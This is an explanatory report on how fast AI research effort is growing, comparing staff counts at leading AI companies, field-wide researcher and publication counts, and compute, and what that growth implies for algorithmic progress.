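# How Fast AI Research Effort Is Growing, and What That Growth Contributes to Algorithmic Progress

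## What research effort means and why its growth matters

AI research effort is everything that goes into finding better ways to build AI systems: researchers, the computers they use to test ideas and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research. A common claim is that this effort roughly doubles each year, and that its growth helps explain why AI algorithms keep improving. The figure comes mostly from staff counts. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) estimates that the number of employees at OpenAI and Anthropic at least doubles every year. Other ways of counting give growth rates from about 1.2x to more than 3x a year. Poor data explain some of that spread, but much of it arises because people measure different things and call them all research effort.

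### Algorithmic efficiency and algorithmic progress

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, a computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the amount of that computation, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute. Algorithmic progress is the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

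In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured how much compute later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures. Hernandez and Brown stopped training each later network when it reached that accuracy, and counted the operations it had used. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as much arithmetic per pass. Algorithmic efficiency therefore rose 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. But the measured gain would have been only 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had nearly reached its final accuracy.

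Progress has been faster in language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5x a year.

Algorithmic progress does not include the gains from using more compute. A company can improve its next model by finding a better method or by training with the old method for longer on more chips, and most companies do both. In an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho describes the usual way of combining the two, which is to multiply the training compute used by the efficiency gain. The product is called "effective compute", the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training compute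 for the largest models has grown about 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly 2–6x. If efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x, and only the 3x counts as algorithmic progress.

The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because it also covers better training data, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Ho prefers "software progress" for that reason. Methods and compute are also not quite as separate as the multiplication suggests, since some methods help mainly in very large training runs.

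### The three parts of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a single quantity, R, with three inputs.

The most familiar measure of research effort is the number of people doing it. Ideally this would count only researchers and engineers who work on AI methods, but companies rarely publish that number, so most estimates use total headcount, which also includes salespeople and lawyers.

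Experiment compute is the computation used for research runs that don't produce a released model. AI research depends heavily on it because researchers can seldom tell from theory alone whether an idea will work. A method may look good in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers also have to test it at large scale.

AI labour is the newest of the three. When a model writes code for an experiment or proposes the next one, it uses inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on this use of inference compute.

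To combine people and chips into one measure of research effort, the paper weights each input by its cost share, the fraction of research spending that goes to it. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift its budget between people and chips until the last dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. At that point, if an input has a 30% cost share, 1% more of it yields 0.3% more research effort. The growth rate of R is then the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by cost share. Companies may misjudge how much their chips or staff contribute, in which case the cost shares reflect their beliefs rather than the actual contributions.

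### Growth factors, log points and doubling times

Growth estimates use several units, which makes them look further apart or closer together than they are. A growth factor is the multiple by which something grows in a year. Its natural logarithm gives the same growth in log points, and dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the log points gives the doubling time in years.

| Growth factor per year | Percentage growth per year | Log points per year | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
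|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23x | 23% | 0.21 | 40 months | 2.8x |
| 2x | 100% | 0.69 | 12 months | 32x |
| 2.3x | 130% | 0.83 | 10 months | 64x |
| 3x | 200% | 1.10 | 7.6 months | 243x |

Small differences in the estimated growth rate compound into large differences in the total. As the last column shows, growth of 2.3x a year instead of 2x doubles the total after five years.

The units are easy to confuse. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on one source that gives staff growth at OpenAI as 0.85 log points and another that gives growth at AI laboratories as 140% a year. These are nearly the same, at 2.3x and 2.4x, but a reader who took 0.85 to mean 85% would get 1.85x for the first. Estimates of algorithmic progress also come in different units. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares one source that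 reports a halving of required compute every 8 months with two others that report progress of 3x and 4x a year. Expressed as halving times, the three estimates are 8, 7½ and 6 months.

Log points are also practical because they add where growth factors multiply, so one can average them. Suppose a company spends half its research budget on people, whose number doubles each year, and half on experiment compute, which triples (the shares are invented). Research effort grows by half of 0.69 plus half of 1.10, about 0.90 log points, or 2.4x. If AI labour instead takes a tenth of the budget and grows tenfold a year, with the rest still split evenly, the total rises to 1.04 log points, or 2.8x. An input with a small share of the budget can therefore noticeably raise the total if it grows fast enough.

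### Why the growth of effort matters as well as its level

A research staff of constant size can sustain steady progress only if new ideas stay as easy to find as the old ones were. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, express a technology's growth rate as the product of the effective number of researchers and research productivity, the growth that each researcher yields. If productivity were constant, a constant number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth indefinitely, but they found productivity falling sharply in case after case.

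Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The pace held for decades, but keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of some 40 chip makers and equipment suppliers and dividing it by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so spending on laboratory equipment counts as effort too. Measured this way, research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014. For crop yields, it fell by about 5% a year. In the US economy as a whole, effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity dropped by a factor of 41. The blog Nintil points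 to a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that found the same pattern outside the United States.

Bloom and colleagues treat the growth rate of chip density as constant, so the fall in productivity they calculate is the inverse of the rise in effort. The result would be the same if chip makers had wasted half of the extra money on duplicate projects. The working paper suggests that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because effort rose so sharply. The 18-fold increase therefore shows that steady progress accompanied rising effort, but it is weaker evidence that progress needed all of the added researchers.

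There are reasons to expect something similar in AI. Tadepalli points out that a field can find each idea only once, and AI has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data or correcting the ratio of training data to model size. Hernandez and Brown likewise thought that rising investment had probably been important in keeping algorithmic progress on trend. If they are right, a company that froze its research effort at today's size would still find improvements, but efficiency would grow more slowly each year. In the growth model used by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress is steady when effort grows steadily, and each doubling of cumulative effort produces a certain number of doublings of efficiency.

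Research effort on chips grew much more slowly, though. It took about four decades to rise 18-fold, doubling roughly every ten years. At twofold growth a year, AI research effort would rise 18-fold in a little over four years.

### Why estimates of the growth differ

Much of the disagreement over how fast research effort is growing comes from choices about whose effort to count, which inputs to include, and which years to cover.

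Estimates of research growth can depend heavily on whose effort is counted, as the chip industry shows. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the part of each firm's research that its patents tied to semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold rather than 18-fold. A broader count gave 26-fold, and the figure for Intel alone was 347-fold. Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its growth mostly reflects a small firm becoming a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic are in much the same position today. A researcher who leaves a university for Anthropic increases Anthropic's staff without increasing the number of AI researchers in the world.

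Measures of the whole field grow far more slowly. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that output of patents and publications doubles only every ten years, a growth rate of about 1.07x a year. Patents and papers are products of research rather than inputs to it, and companies keep many of their findings secret, so this is at best a rough measure of effort. Still, the gap between 1.07x and 2x is too wide for noise in the staff counts to explain.

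Counting compute as well as labour, by contrast, usually raises the estimate. Tadepalli counts research labour alone and estimates growth of 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4x, with a range from 1.9x to 3.2x. Cunningham and colleagues include compute and assume 3x for research effort as a whole, but they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows the cost shares. At some companies, spending on compute has grown faster than hiring. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that this spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. But those totals include spending outside research and measure dollars rather than computation, so neither figure can be used directly as the growth rate of experiment compute.

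Research effort has only recently begun growing at its current pace. Hernandez and Brown cite figures showing that private investment in AI start-ups, public offerings and acquisitions together rose about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, or 1.3x a year. Investment is a loose proxy for research, but nothing in that period resembles the staff growth at leading companies since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

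Dates matter most when comparing growth in effort with growth in efficiency, because the two series seldom cover the same period. Tadepalli acknowledges that his calculation has this problem. It pairs staff growth measured largely since late 2022 with efficiency gains in running models between April 2024 and November 2025. If hiring sped up or slowed down between those periods, the ratio of the two growth rates would change even if researchers had become no better or worse at finding ideas.

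## Staff counts at the leading AI companies

"About twofold" is a rough summary of published estimates of staff growth, which range from 1.4x a year at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI division, to about 3x at Anthropic. Estimates for OpenAI alone range from 1.7x to 2.3x. All of these figures count employees of every kind, so they match the growth of research labour only if researchers have remained a constant share of the staff.

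### The estimates behind the twofold figure

Heninger collected dated headcounts for the leading AI companies up to about September 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate for three of them. OpenAI's staff grew 2.0x a year, to about 7,400 employees, and Anthropic's grew 2.4x a year, to about 2,300. Google DeepMind's grew more slowly, at 1.4x a year, to about 6,700. Heninger found too few counts to fit a trend for Meta's AI division, Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, all of which were smaller than the other three.

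Most of Heninger's counts came from market-research firms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes another collection, launched on 30 September 2025, that relies on company statements and press reports instead. When Heninger fitted those counts, OpenAI's estimated growth fell to 1.7x and Anthropic's rose to 3x. The geometric mean for the two companies hardly changed, from 2.2x with the market-research counts to 2.3x with Epoch AI's, so both collections support the twofold figure for the pair.

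The two estimates behind Tadepalli's 2.4x cover only the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, gave the figure of 0.85 log points (2.3x) for OpenAI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2.4x for AI laboratories and presents an economic model of how progress in one field of research speeds up others.

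The agreement between the three numbers is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three may well come from one set of press reports. Davidson and colleagues used Epoch AI's data, and Ho and Whitfill probably drew on the same counts.

| Estimate | Company | Years | Main source of the counts | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger | OpenAI | Long run, to 2025 | Market-research firms | 2.0x |
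| Heninger | Anthropic | Long run, to 2025 | Market-research firms | 2.4x |
| Heninger | Google DeepMind | Long run, to 2025 | One main source, some press reports | 1.4x |
| Heninger's fit to Epoch AI's data | OpenAI | Long run, to 2025 | Company statements and press | 1.7x |
| Heninger's fit to Epoch AI's data | Anthropic | Long run, to 2025 | Company statements and press | 3x |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI | Since November 2022 | Staff counts over time | 2.3x |
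| Davidson and colleagues | AI laboratories | Since November 2022 | Epoch AI's data | 2.4x |

The 1.7x and 2.3x estimates for OpenAI seem to differ because they cover different periods. Epoch AI records 52 people at OpenAI in 2016, and the company had 375 in February 2023, which is growth of only 1.4x a year. A line fitted to the whole history averages those slow years with the faster ones after ChatGPT, while Ho and Whitfill start when the faster growth began. The later period is the relevant one for comparison with recent algorithmic progress.

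Ho and Whitfill also remark in a footnote that AI companies are almost doubling their headcounts each year, which is lower than 2.3x. The difference is more likely to come from covering different companies than from confusing log points with percentages, since they state that their growth rates use natural logarithms and press counts for OpenAI support the higher figure. The 2.3x figure (0.85 in natural logs) is for OpenAI alone. The leading companies as a group have grown more slowly because Google DeepMind is large and has grown least. If Heninger's three companies each grew for one more year at the fitted rates, their combined staff would go from 16,400 to 29,700, which is almost double (1.8x).

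### How the counts are made

Public headcounts come from several kinds of sources, which differ slightly in whom they include. Some come from the company itself. OpenAI's figure of 52 for 2016 is from its non-profit's tax return, which counts everyone employed during the calendar year, including anyone who left before December. Others come from press reports. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, news organisations reported that more than 700 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave with him.

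Market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ produce most of the rest. They sell regular estimates of many companies' headcounts, so their series are long and dense. They don't always publish their methods, which can include scraping LinkedIn profiles, surveying companies and reading publicly available news reports. A scraped count could easily include contractors who name the company on their profiles, or former employees who haven't updated theirs.

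Epoch AI avoids these firms because it wants sources that readers can check. It looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff and tries to exclude part-time workers such as data contractors, though Epoch AI's *AI companies* warns that the reports don't measure this consistently. It also rates each count as "Confident" or "Likely", based on how credible and specific the report is. However, few such reports exist. Epoch AI's database covers eleven companies but has only 51 staff records, and only five of those have a second source. A growth rate for one company can therefore depend on a few numbers.

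Press and market-research figures for OpenAI's staff count agreed until the end of 2023. Since then, the market-research figures have been about twice as high. Heninger could not explain the gap and thought both kinds of source had good reason to be accurate. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher figures.

A later report also favours the lower counts. According to AIScroll's *OpenAI Doubles Down*, OpenAI planned to double its staff to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which implies that it had roughly 4,000 when it made the plan. That fits the press series but not the other, in which OpenAI already had 7,400 employees in September 2025. AIScroll is a minor news site and a weak source, and the 8,000 is a target rather than a count.

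The date of a staff count can be as uncertain as its size. Epoch AI notes that companies' staff figures appear sporadically, and that a number in today's news may be months old. If a company's staff doubles every year, a count that is six months out of date is 29% too low. Mixing current and outdated counts can distort the estimated growth rate, whereas a uniform six-month delay would shift the whole series without changing the rate.

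Some published headcounts are extrapolations. To calculate revenue per employee, Epoch AI needs staff numbers as recent as its revenue numbers. It usually doesn't have them, so it assumes that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. That is reasonable for its purpose, but measuring growth from the resulting headcount would only return the rate Epoch assumed.

### From two counts to a growth rate

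The simplest way to estimate annual staff growth is to divide a later count by an earlier one and raise the result to the power of one over the number of years between them. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter of the technology news outlet The Information, reported that OpenAI's staff grew from 375 in February 2023 to 770 late in the year. If the second count is from November, staff grew 2.05-fold in nine months, or 2.6x a year. But the first count could be from the start or the end of February, and that alone moves the estimate between about 2.5x and 2.7x.

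Uncertain dates also affect estimates based on many staff counts. Heninger dated a count to 1 July if the source gave only the year, and to the first of the month if it gave only the month and year. Other choices would have changed the growth rate by up to 0.4x a year, which is as large as the difference between Heninger's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Mixing two kinds of source distorts growth estimates more. The press count for OpenAI in November 2023 is 770, and the market-research figure for September 2025 is 7,400. Together they imply that staff grew 9.6-fold in 22 months, or 3.4x a year, well above any published estimate for the company. If the true figure in September 2025 was half as large, about 3,700, staff grew 2.35x a year. This is 0.86 in log points, almost exactly what Ho and Whitfill report.

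A counting error distorts the growth estimate more when the period is short. If the later count is too high by a factor k and T years separate the two counts, the estimate is too high by ln(k)/T log points a year. A factor of two over 22 months adds 0.38 log points, enough to turn 2.35x into 3.4x. Over nine years the same error adds only 0.08, which turns 2x into 2.16x. But long series mix the slow years before ChatGPT with the fast years after it, so a better estimate of current growth requires better counts.

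Using a single source does not guarantee an accurate growth rate either. The market-research figures for OpenAI matched the press figures in 2023 but were double them afterwards, so the market-research firms may have changed whom they counted. If they did, a growth rate calculated from their figures alone, starting in late 2023, would contain much the same error as one calculated from mixed sources.

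### The counts in 2026

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists 23 November 2026 as the latest update to the company database. The best new number from that autumn is Anthropic's staff count of about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. It comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, as reported by 梁 (2026) in *Anthropic招股书里的秘密*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. This number is the best because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, and because it has an exact date, which few of the other counts do.

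The same article reports about 940 employees at the end of 2024, but doesn't make clear whether that number also comes from the prospectus. Pasricha's newsletter gives two earlier counts.

| Date | Anthropic's employees | Source | Annual growth since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | Pasricha | |
| Late 2023 | 300 | Pasricha | 3.5x or more |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 梁 | 2.7x to 3.1x |
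| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 梁 | 2.7x |

Anthropic's staff grew 3.0x a year over the whole period, the same rate Heninger found in Epoch AI's data. Growth has slowed to 2.7x a year since 2023, as one would expect of a company that began with 85 people.

The new count can be compared with the two trends that Heninger fitted a year earlier. The trend based on market-research data projected 11,000 Anthropic employees in July 2027, which implies about 5,700 at the end of September 2026. The steeper trend, based on Epoch AI's data, implies about 6,100 at that date. The actual number was 7% below the first figure and 14% below the second, which are small errors for a year's extrapolation at such a young company.

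The Huxiu article also puts Anthropic's staff at 178 "in 2023", without saying when in the year, while Pasricha puts it at 300 late that year. Both could be right, because a company that grew from 85 to 300 would have passed 178 around the middle of the year, and 178 is also close to the year's average. But someone who took 178 as a year-end count would conclude that Anthropic grew 5.3-fold in 2024, when the increase from 300 was 3.1-fold.

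OpenAI's recent growth is harder to estimate. Its reported plan to double its staff to 8,000 by December implies that it had about 4,000 employees at some point in the first half of 2026. If so, its staff had grown between 1.9x and 2.2x a year since November 2023, which is slower than in 2023 and close to the twofold figure. Reaching the 8,000 target on time would mean that growth had sped up again.

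Smaller companies also grew quickly. Pasricha reported that Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, went from 150 employees in January 2023 to 275 late that year.

### Employees and researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic had few products to sell when ChatGPT came out, but they have since become large businesses, and much of their hiring is now for roles that serve customers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the leading companies' job openings in early March 2026 by type of role. Sales and related roles made up 31% of the openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

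Much of the increase in sales hiring was in technical jobs. Engineers who help customers use AI in their businesses made up 11% of Anthropic's openings and 17% of OpenAI's. They may have the same training as research engineers, so even a count of technical staff would overstate the number who work on better methods.

If the research share of new hires is that low, the number of researchers is growing more slowly than total headcount. Suppose a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves. The number of researchers then grows by a factor of 1 + h/s, where h is the research share of the new hires and s is the research share of the original staff. The table shows this factor for three hypothetical values of s, using the two research shares from the vacancies as h.

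| Research share of staff at the start | Growth in researchers if 7% of hires are researchers | Growth in researchers if 12% of hires are researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| 30% | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 1.1x | 1.2x |

Headcount doubles in every row. A company can therefore report twofold growth while its research staff grows by a fifth, and this alone could explain much of the gap between the low and high estimates of research effort.

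The calculation assumes that vacancies resemble hires, and Denain and Hutcheson caution against that assumption. One listing for a research engineer may lead to ten hires, or to none. OpenAI's 21 vacancies for chip design were 3% of its total, so it had roughly 700 listings, but its plan to reach 8,000 employees required about 4,000 more people. Either each listing stood for several jobs or new listings kept replacing the old ones. If research listings stand for more jobs than sales listings do, or if companies fill unadvertised research jobs through personal contacts, then the 7% and 12% figures are too low.

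Estimates of research staff may depend more on how one classifies engineers than on how many salespeople a company hires. Sales and research together made up 43% of Anthropic's vacancies and 35% of OpenAI's. More than half of the openings were in other kinds of work, some of which contributes to AI methods. For example, Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error, though the same team also manages outside suppliers. If a third of Anthropic's remaining vacancies contributed to research in this way, the research share of its openings would rise from 12% to 31%.

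Not all research at these companies improves the methods behind their main models. In March 2026, OpenAI was also advertising seven jobs in robotics and fifteen on a consumer device. A robotics researcher counts as research staff but may contribute little to the efficiency of language models.

Over several years, a falling research share lowers the growth rate less than the table suggests. The number of researchers equals headcount times the research share, so the growth rates of headcount and research share add in log points. If the research share at OpenAI had halved in the four years after ChatGPT (again an invented number), that would take 0.17 log points a year off the 0.85 that Ho and Whitfill report, and the number of researchers would still have grown by just under 2x a year. The twofold figure may therefore be about right for OpenAI's researchers since 2022, even though it is a little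 low for the company's staff and too high for its researchers in the latest year.

Public headcounts seldom break down staff by function, which would resolve much of this uncertainty. Sixteen of Epoch AI's 51 records of company staff counts are for a division of a larger company. These separate Google's AI staff from the rest of Google, but not researchers from other staff in the division. Anthropic has some of the data needed for a breakdown by function. Tadepalli describes a study by Favaro and Wright (2026) that divided Anthropic's model research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Favaro and Wright published only aggregate shares, not the list of tasks.

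Google DeepMind's headcount should be closer to a count of people who build AI. Google's existing sales organisation sells Google DeepMind's models, and Epoch AI points out that many of the support staff whom OpenAI counts as employees have counterparts at Google who don't appear in Google DeepMind's numbers. Its headcount has grown 1.4x a year, the slowest of the three, which fits the idea that commercial hiring explains part of the faster growth at the other two. But Google DeepMind is also older and started from a larger base, and half of Heninger's counts for it come from a single source. Its numbers also include a 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group, which enlarged the division without adding researchers to Google.

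A company's headcount also depends on how much work it outsources. Models learn partly from examples that people write or grade, and most leading companies either pay outside firms for this work or don't disclose it. Denain and Hutcheson found that xAI was advertising 27 such jobs in-house. Two companies that use the same amount of labour can therefore report different staff numbers, and a company that brings outside work in-house appears to grow.

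### Differences between researchers

Even an exact count of researchers would weight them all equally. The standard economic model of research makes the same assumption and adds up everyone's contribution into one total, so a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model in which weaker AI systems cannot do some research tasks, however many copies run.

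That change deals with differences between AI systems and people, but human researchers in Tadepalli's model are still interchangeable with one another. The growth rate the model uses for research labour also comes from staff counts. So the objection about the students applies to Tadepalli's own estimate of 2.4x too.

Differences in researchers' ability affect the growth rate of research effort only if average ability changes. If the best tenth of researchers always produced most of the useful ideas, and always made up a tenth of the staff, doubling the staff would double the useful research. Headcount growth would overstate the growth in research effort if companies that hired faster had to accept weaker candidates, and understate it if fame and money let them attract stronger ones. If staff doubled every year, a 10% annual fall in the average researcher's contribution would reduce growth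 in research effort to 1.8x a year, and a 10% rise would increase it to 2.2x. Headcounts give every researcher equal weight. Bloom and colleagues partly avoided this problem for computer chips by starting from research spending, which gives more weight to expensive researchers.

Experience is easier to measure. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five had been there for less than 21 months. New researchers need time to learn a company's code and methods, and teaching them takes up their colleagues' time. If a company grows at a steady rate, the share of newcomers stays the same and their inexperience doesn't affect how fast its research capacity grows. When hiring speeds up, as it did after ChatGPT, headcount grows faster than research capacity, which catches up when hiring slows.

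## Counts of researchers across the whole field

Most AI researchers work outside the leading companies, at universities, smaller companies and public laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 16,400 employees of all kinds in 2025. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the world economy, assumes a total of 50,000 AI researchers. Estimates of the whole field's growth range from 1.07x to about 1.3x a year, well below the roughly 2x growth of the leading companies' staff.

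A small group can double without much effect on the total. Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 researchers work at the leading companies (an invented number), and that this group doubles in a year while the other 45,000 grow by 15%. The whole field then grows by only 23.5%. If both groups kept growing at these rates, the field's growth rate would move closer to that of the leading companies. After three years, the leading companies would employ 37% of all researchers, and the field would be growing by almost half each year.

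### Papers, patents and census records

Douglas and Verstyuk found that the number of AI papers and patents doubled every ten years, on average, over about five decades. They counted papers in the "artificial intelligence" category of Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and patents that matched a search for the same phrase in Espacenet, the European Patent Office's database. Before 2000, their series has only one data point per decade.

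AI patents have grown faster than their long-run average since 2012, doubling every two and a half to three years, or about 1.3x a year. Douglas and Verstyuk report no such acceleration in papers. Some of the rise in patents may come from relabeling, since inventors have had good commercial reasons to start describing their software as artificial intelligence.

Douglas and Verstyuk counted researchers using US census data on people employed as "computer systems analysts and computer scientists" between 1970 and 2022. This occupation grew faster than the US workforce, but its growth has slowed substantially since 2000. People in it have earned a constant premium over average pay since 1970, which Douglas and Verstyuk take as support for counting workers without adjusting for skill.

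Many of the computer scientists in the census data don't work on AI. This doesn't affect Douglas and Verstyuk's estimate of growth as long as AI researchers remain a constant share of the total. However, they doubt that AI's share of computer use has stayed constant. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was equal to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022, so AI's share has probably risen a lot. If computer scientists moved into AI in the same way, the census data understate the growth in the number of AI researchers.

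### The estimate of 23% a year

Tadepalli states that research and engineering staff "across the sector" grow by about 23% a year, but gives no source for the figure and doesn't specify which years or employers it covers. The figure appears in an appendix as an alternative to the leading companies' headcounts, and the main calculation doesn't use it. Replacing the companies' 2.4x annual growth with 1.23x would make the estimated returns to research about four times as high.

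Davidson and colleagues give a much higher growth rate, 110% a year (2.1x), for software researchers, a group that sounds similar. But Tadepalli points out that they inferred this number from the other values in their model rather than counting researchers. The figure is therefore not independent evidence that the wider field is doubling.

### GATE's 50,000 researchers

GATE uses $5 billion as its starting value for how much the world spends each year on improving AI software. It assumes that 50,000 people now do AI research, at a cost of $100,000 each per year. The headcount is a ballpark figure based on a 2019 report by Benaich and Hogarth, who found about 20,000 different authors on that year's machine-learning papers.

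GATE's table of default values gives the starting value as $5 billion, with a range from $1 billion to $25 billion, and a later calculation also uses $5 billion. A heading in the appendix gives $10 billion, which looks like a mistake.

The $5 billion covers only people, because GATE treats researchers' effort as the main source of algorithmic improvements at present. For research on computer hardware, GATE starts from company budgets instead. Intel spent $17.5 billion on research and development in 2022. GATE assumes that about 100 firms do significant hardware research, and that the second-largest spends half as much as Intel, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The total is about $90 billion, which GATE rounds up to $100 billion. This is 20 times the software figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because Intel's budget pays for equipment and test chips as well as salaries,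 while the software figure leaves out the compute that researchers use.

An error in the $5 billion figure for research spending would have little effect on GATE's results. In the model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to research spending raised to the power of 0.14. The constant of proportionality is set so that efficiency initially grows 70% a year. If actual spending were $10 billion, the constant would be 9% lower.

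The author count is more useful as a rough check on growth. The number of researchers rose from 20,000 in 2019 to 50,000 at the start of 2025, or about 1.2x a year, which is close to Tadepalli's 23%. True growth could be lower, because GATE doesn't separate new researchers from the allowance for people who never publish. Growth near 2x a year is hard to believe for the whole field, since doubling every year from 20,000 would have produced about 900,000 researchers by the start of 2025.

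### Why papers are a poor count of people

AI publications were still growing according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford University. China now leads in the number of publications, in its share of citations and in patents granted. But a rise in papers need not mean a rise in researchers. The number of papers equals the number of researchers, times the papers each one works on, divided by the authors per paper. In log points:

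growth in papers = growth in researchers + growth in papers per researcher − growth in authors per paper

Submission counts for the main machine-learning conferences have the same weakness. They also include some papers more than once, because authors often resubmit a rejected paper to another conference.

AI has probably raised the number of papers per researcher. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier, which is growth of 1.4x (0.35 log points) a year. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

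arXiv also covers physics, mathematics and other subjects, so its total can't measure the AI field. It does show how much faster paper counts can grow than researcher counts. If the number of researchers posting there grew by 23% a year, or 0.21 log points, and teams stayed the same size, the remaining 0.14 log points of growth in papers would mean that the average researcher worked on 15% more papers each year.

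Secrecy makes publication-based counts understate research effort at the leading companies. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, publishes AI indicators for individual companies. According to ETO's *Documentation*, these count only the research papers a company has released publicly. A company that hired hundreds of researchers and stopped publishing would appear in this data to be winding down its research.

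ETO measures recent growth as the average yearly percentage increase over three years, which can mislead when a company publishes only a few papers. If a company's annual output went from 20 papers to 40, back to 20 and then stayed there, the yearly changes would be +100%, −50% and 0%. Their simple average is +17%, although output hasn't grown.

*Talent in talent out*, by the European think tank interface, compares the numbers of AI researchers and engineers in different countries. It finds that, for the first time in years, more of them are moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. These moves change the national totals but not the world total.

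| What grows | Source | Years | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers and patents | Douglas and Verstyuk | About five decades | 1.07x |
| AI patents | Douglas and Verstyuk | Since 2012 | 1.3x |
| Research and engineering staff | Tadepalli | Not stated | 1.23x |
| AI researchers | Calculated from *GATE* | 2019 to 2025 | 1.2x or less |
| Papers in all subjects | arXiv | 2024 to 2026 | 1.4x |

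The three middle rows agree fairly well, but each has a serious flaw: patent counts don't measure the number of researchers, the staff figure has no source, and GATE's 50,000 is a guess. The most plausible growth estimate for the field is 1.2x to 1.3x, but it could be off by a good deal.

### The field or the frontier

The case for counting the whole field is that anyone can use published ideas. Tadepalli's examples of easy gains are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the ratio of data to model size. Both come from papers published in 2022, and any company could adopt them without hiring the people who wrote the papers.

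*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the research institute Forethought, measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. It compares this number with efficiency gains in image recognition, translation, game playing, language models and algorithms in general. No single company produced all of those gains, so one company's staff count would be the wrong comparison. The same is true of some estimates for language models alone. For example, Tadepalli uses one that covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and OpenAI still had only 52 employees in 2016.

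Counts across the whole field may be a poor measure of the research effort behind recent progress in the most capable models. Few organisations outside the leading companies can afford to test new methods at large scale, and the companies disclose less about what they find. Cunningham and colleagues describe even the estimates of training compute for models since 2024 as uncertain. If the methods behind the newest models come from a company's own staff and stay secret, the count should cover the people who developed them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look at staff growth at the leading companies, which is 2–3x a year, and ask the companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers.

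Most cases lie between these extremes, since the leading companies can use part of what others discover. Let F be the number of researchers at the leading companies, W the number elsewhere, and θ the share of outside work that the companies can use. The effort behind their models is then F + θW. The table applies this formula to the invented numbers from the start of the section, where the number of researchers at the leading companies doubles from 5,000 in a year and the number elsewhere grows by 15% from 45,000.

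| Share of outside work the companies can use | Growth in the effort behind their models |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2x |
| 50% | 1.3x |
| 10% | 1.6x |
| None | 2.0x |

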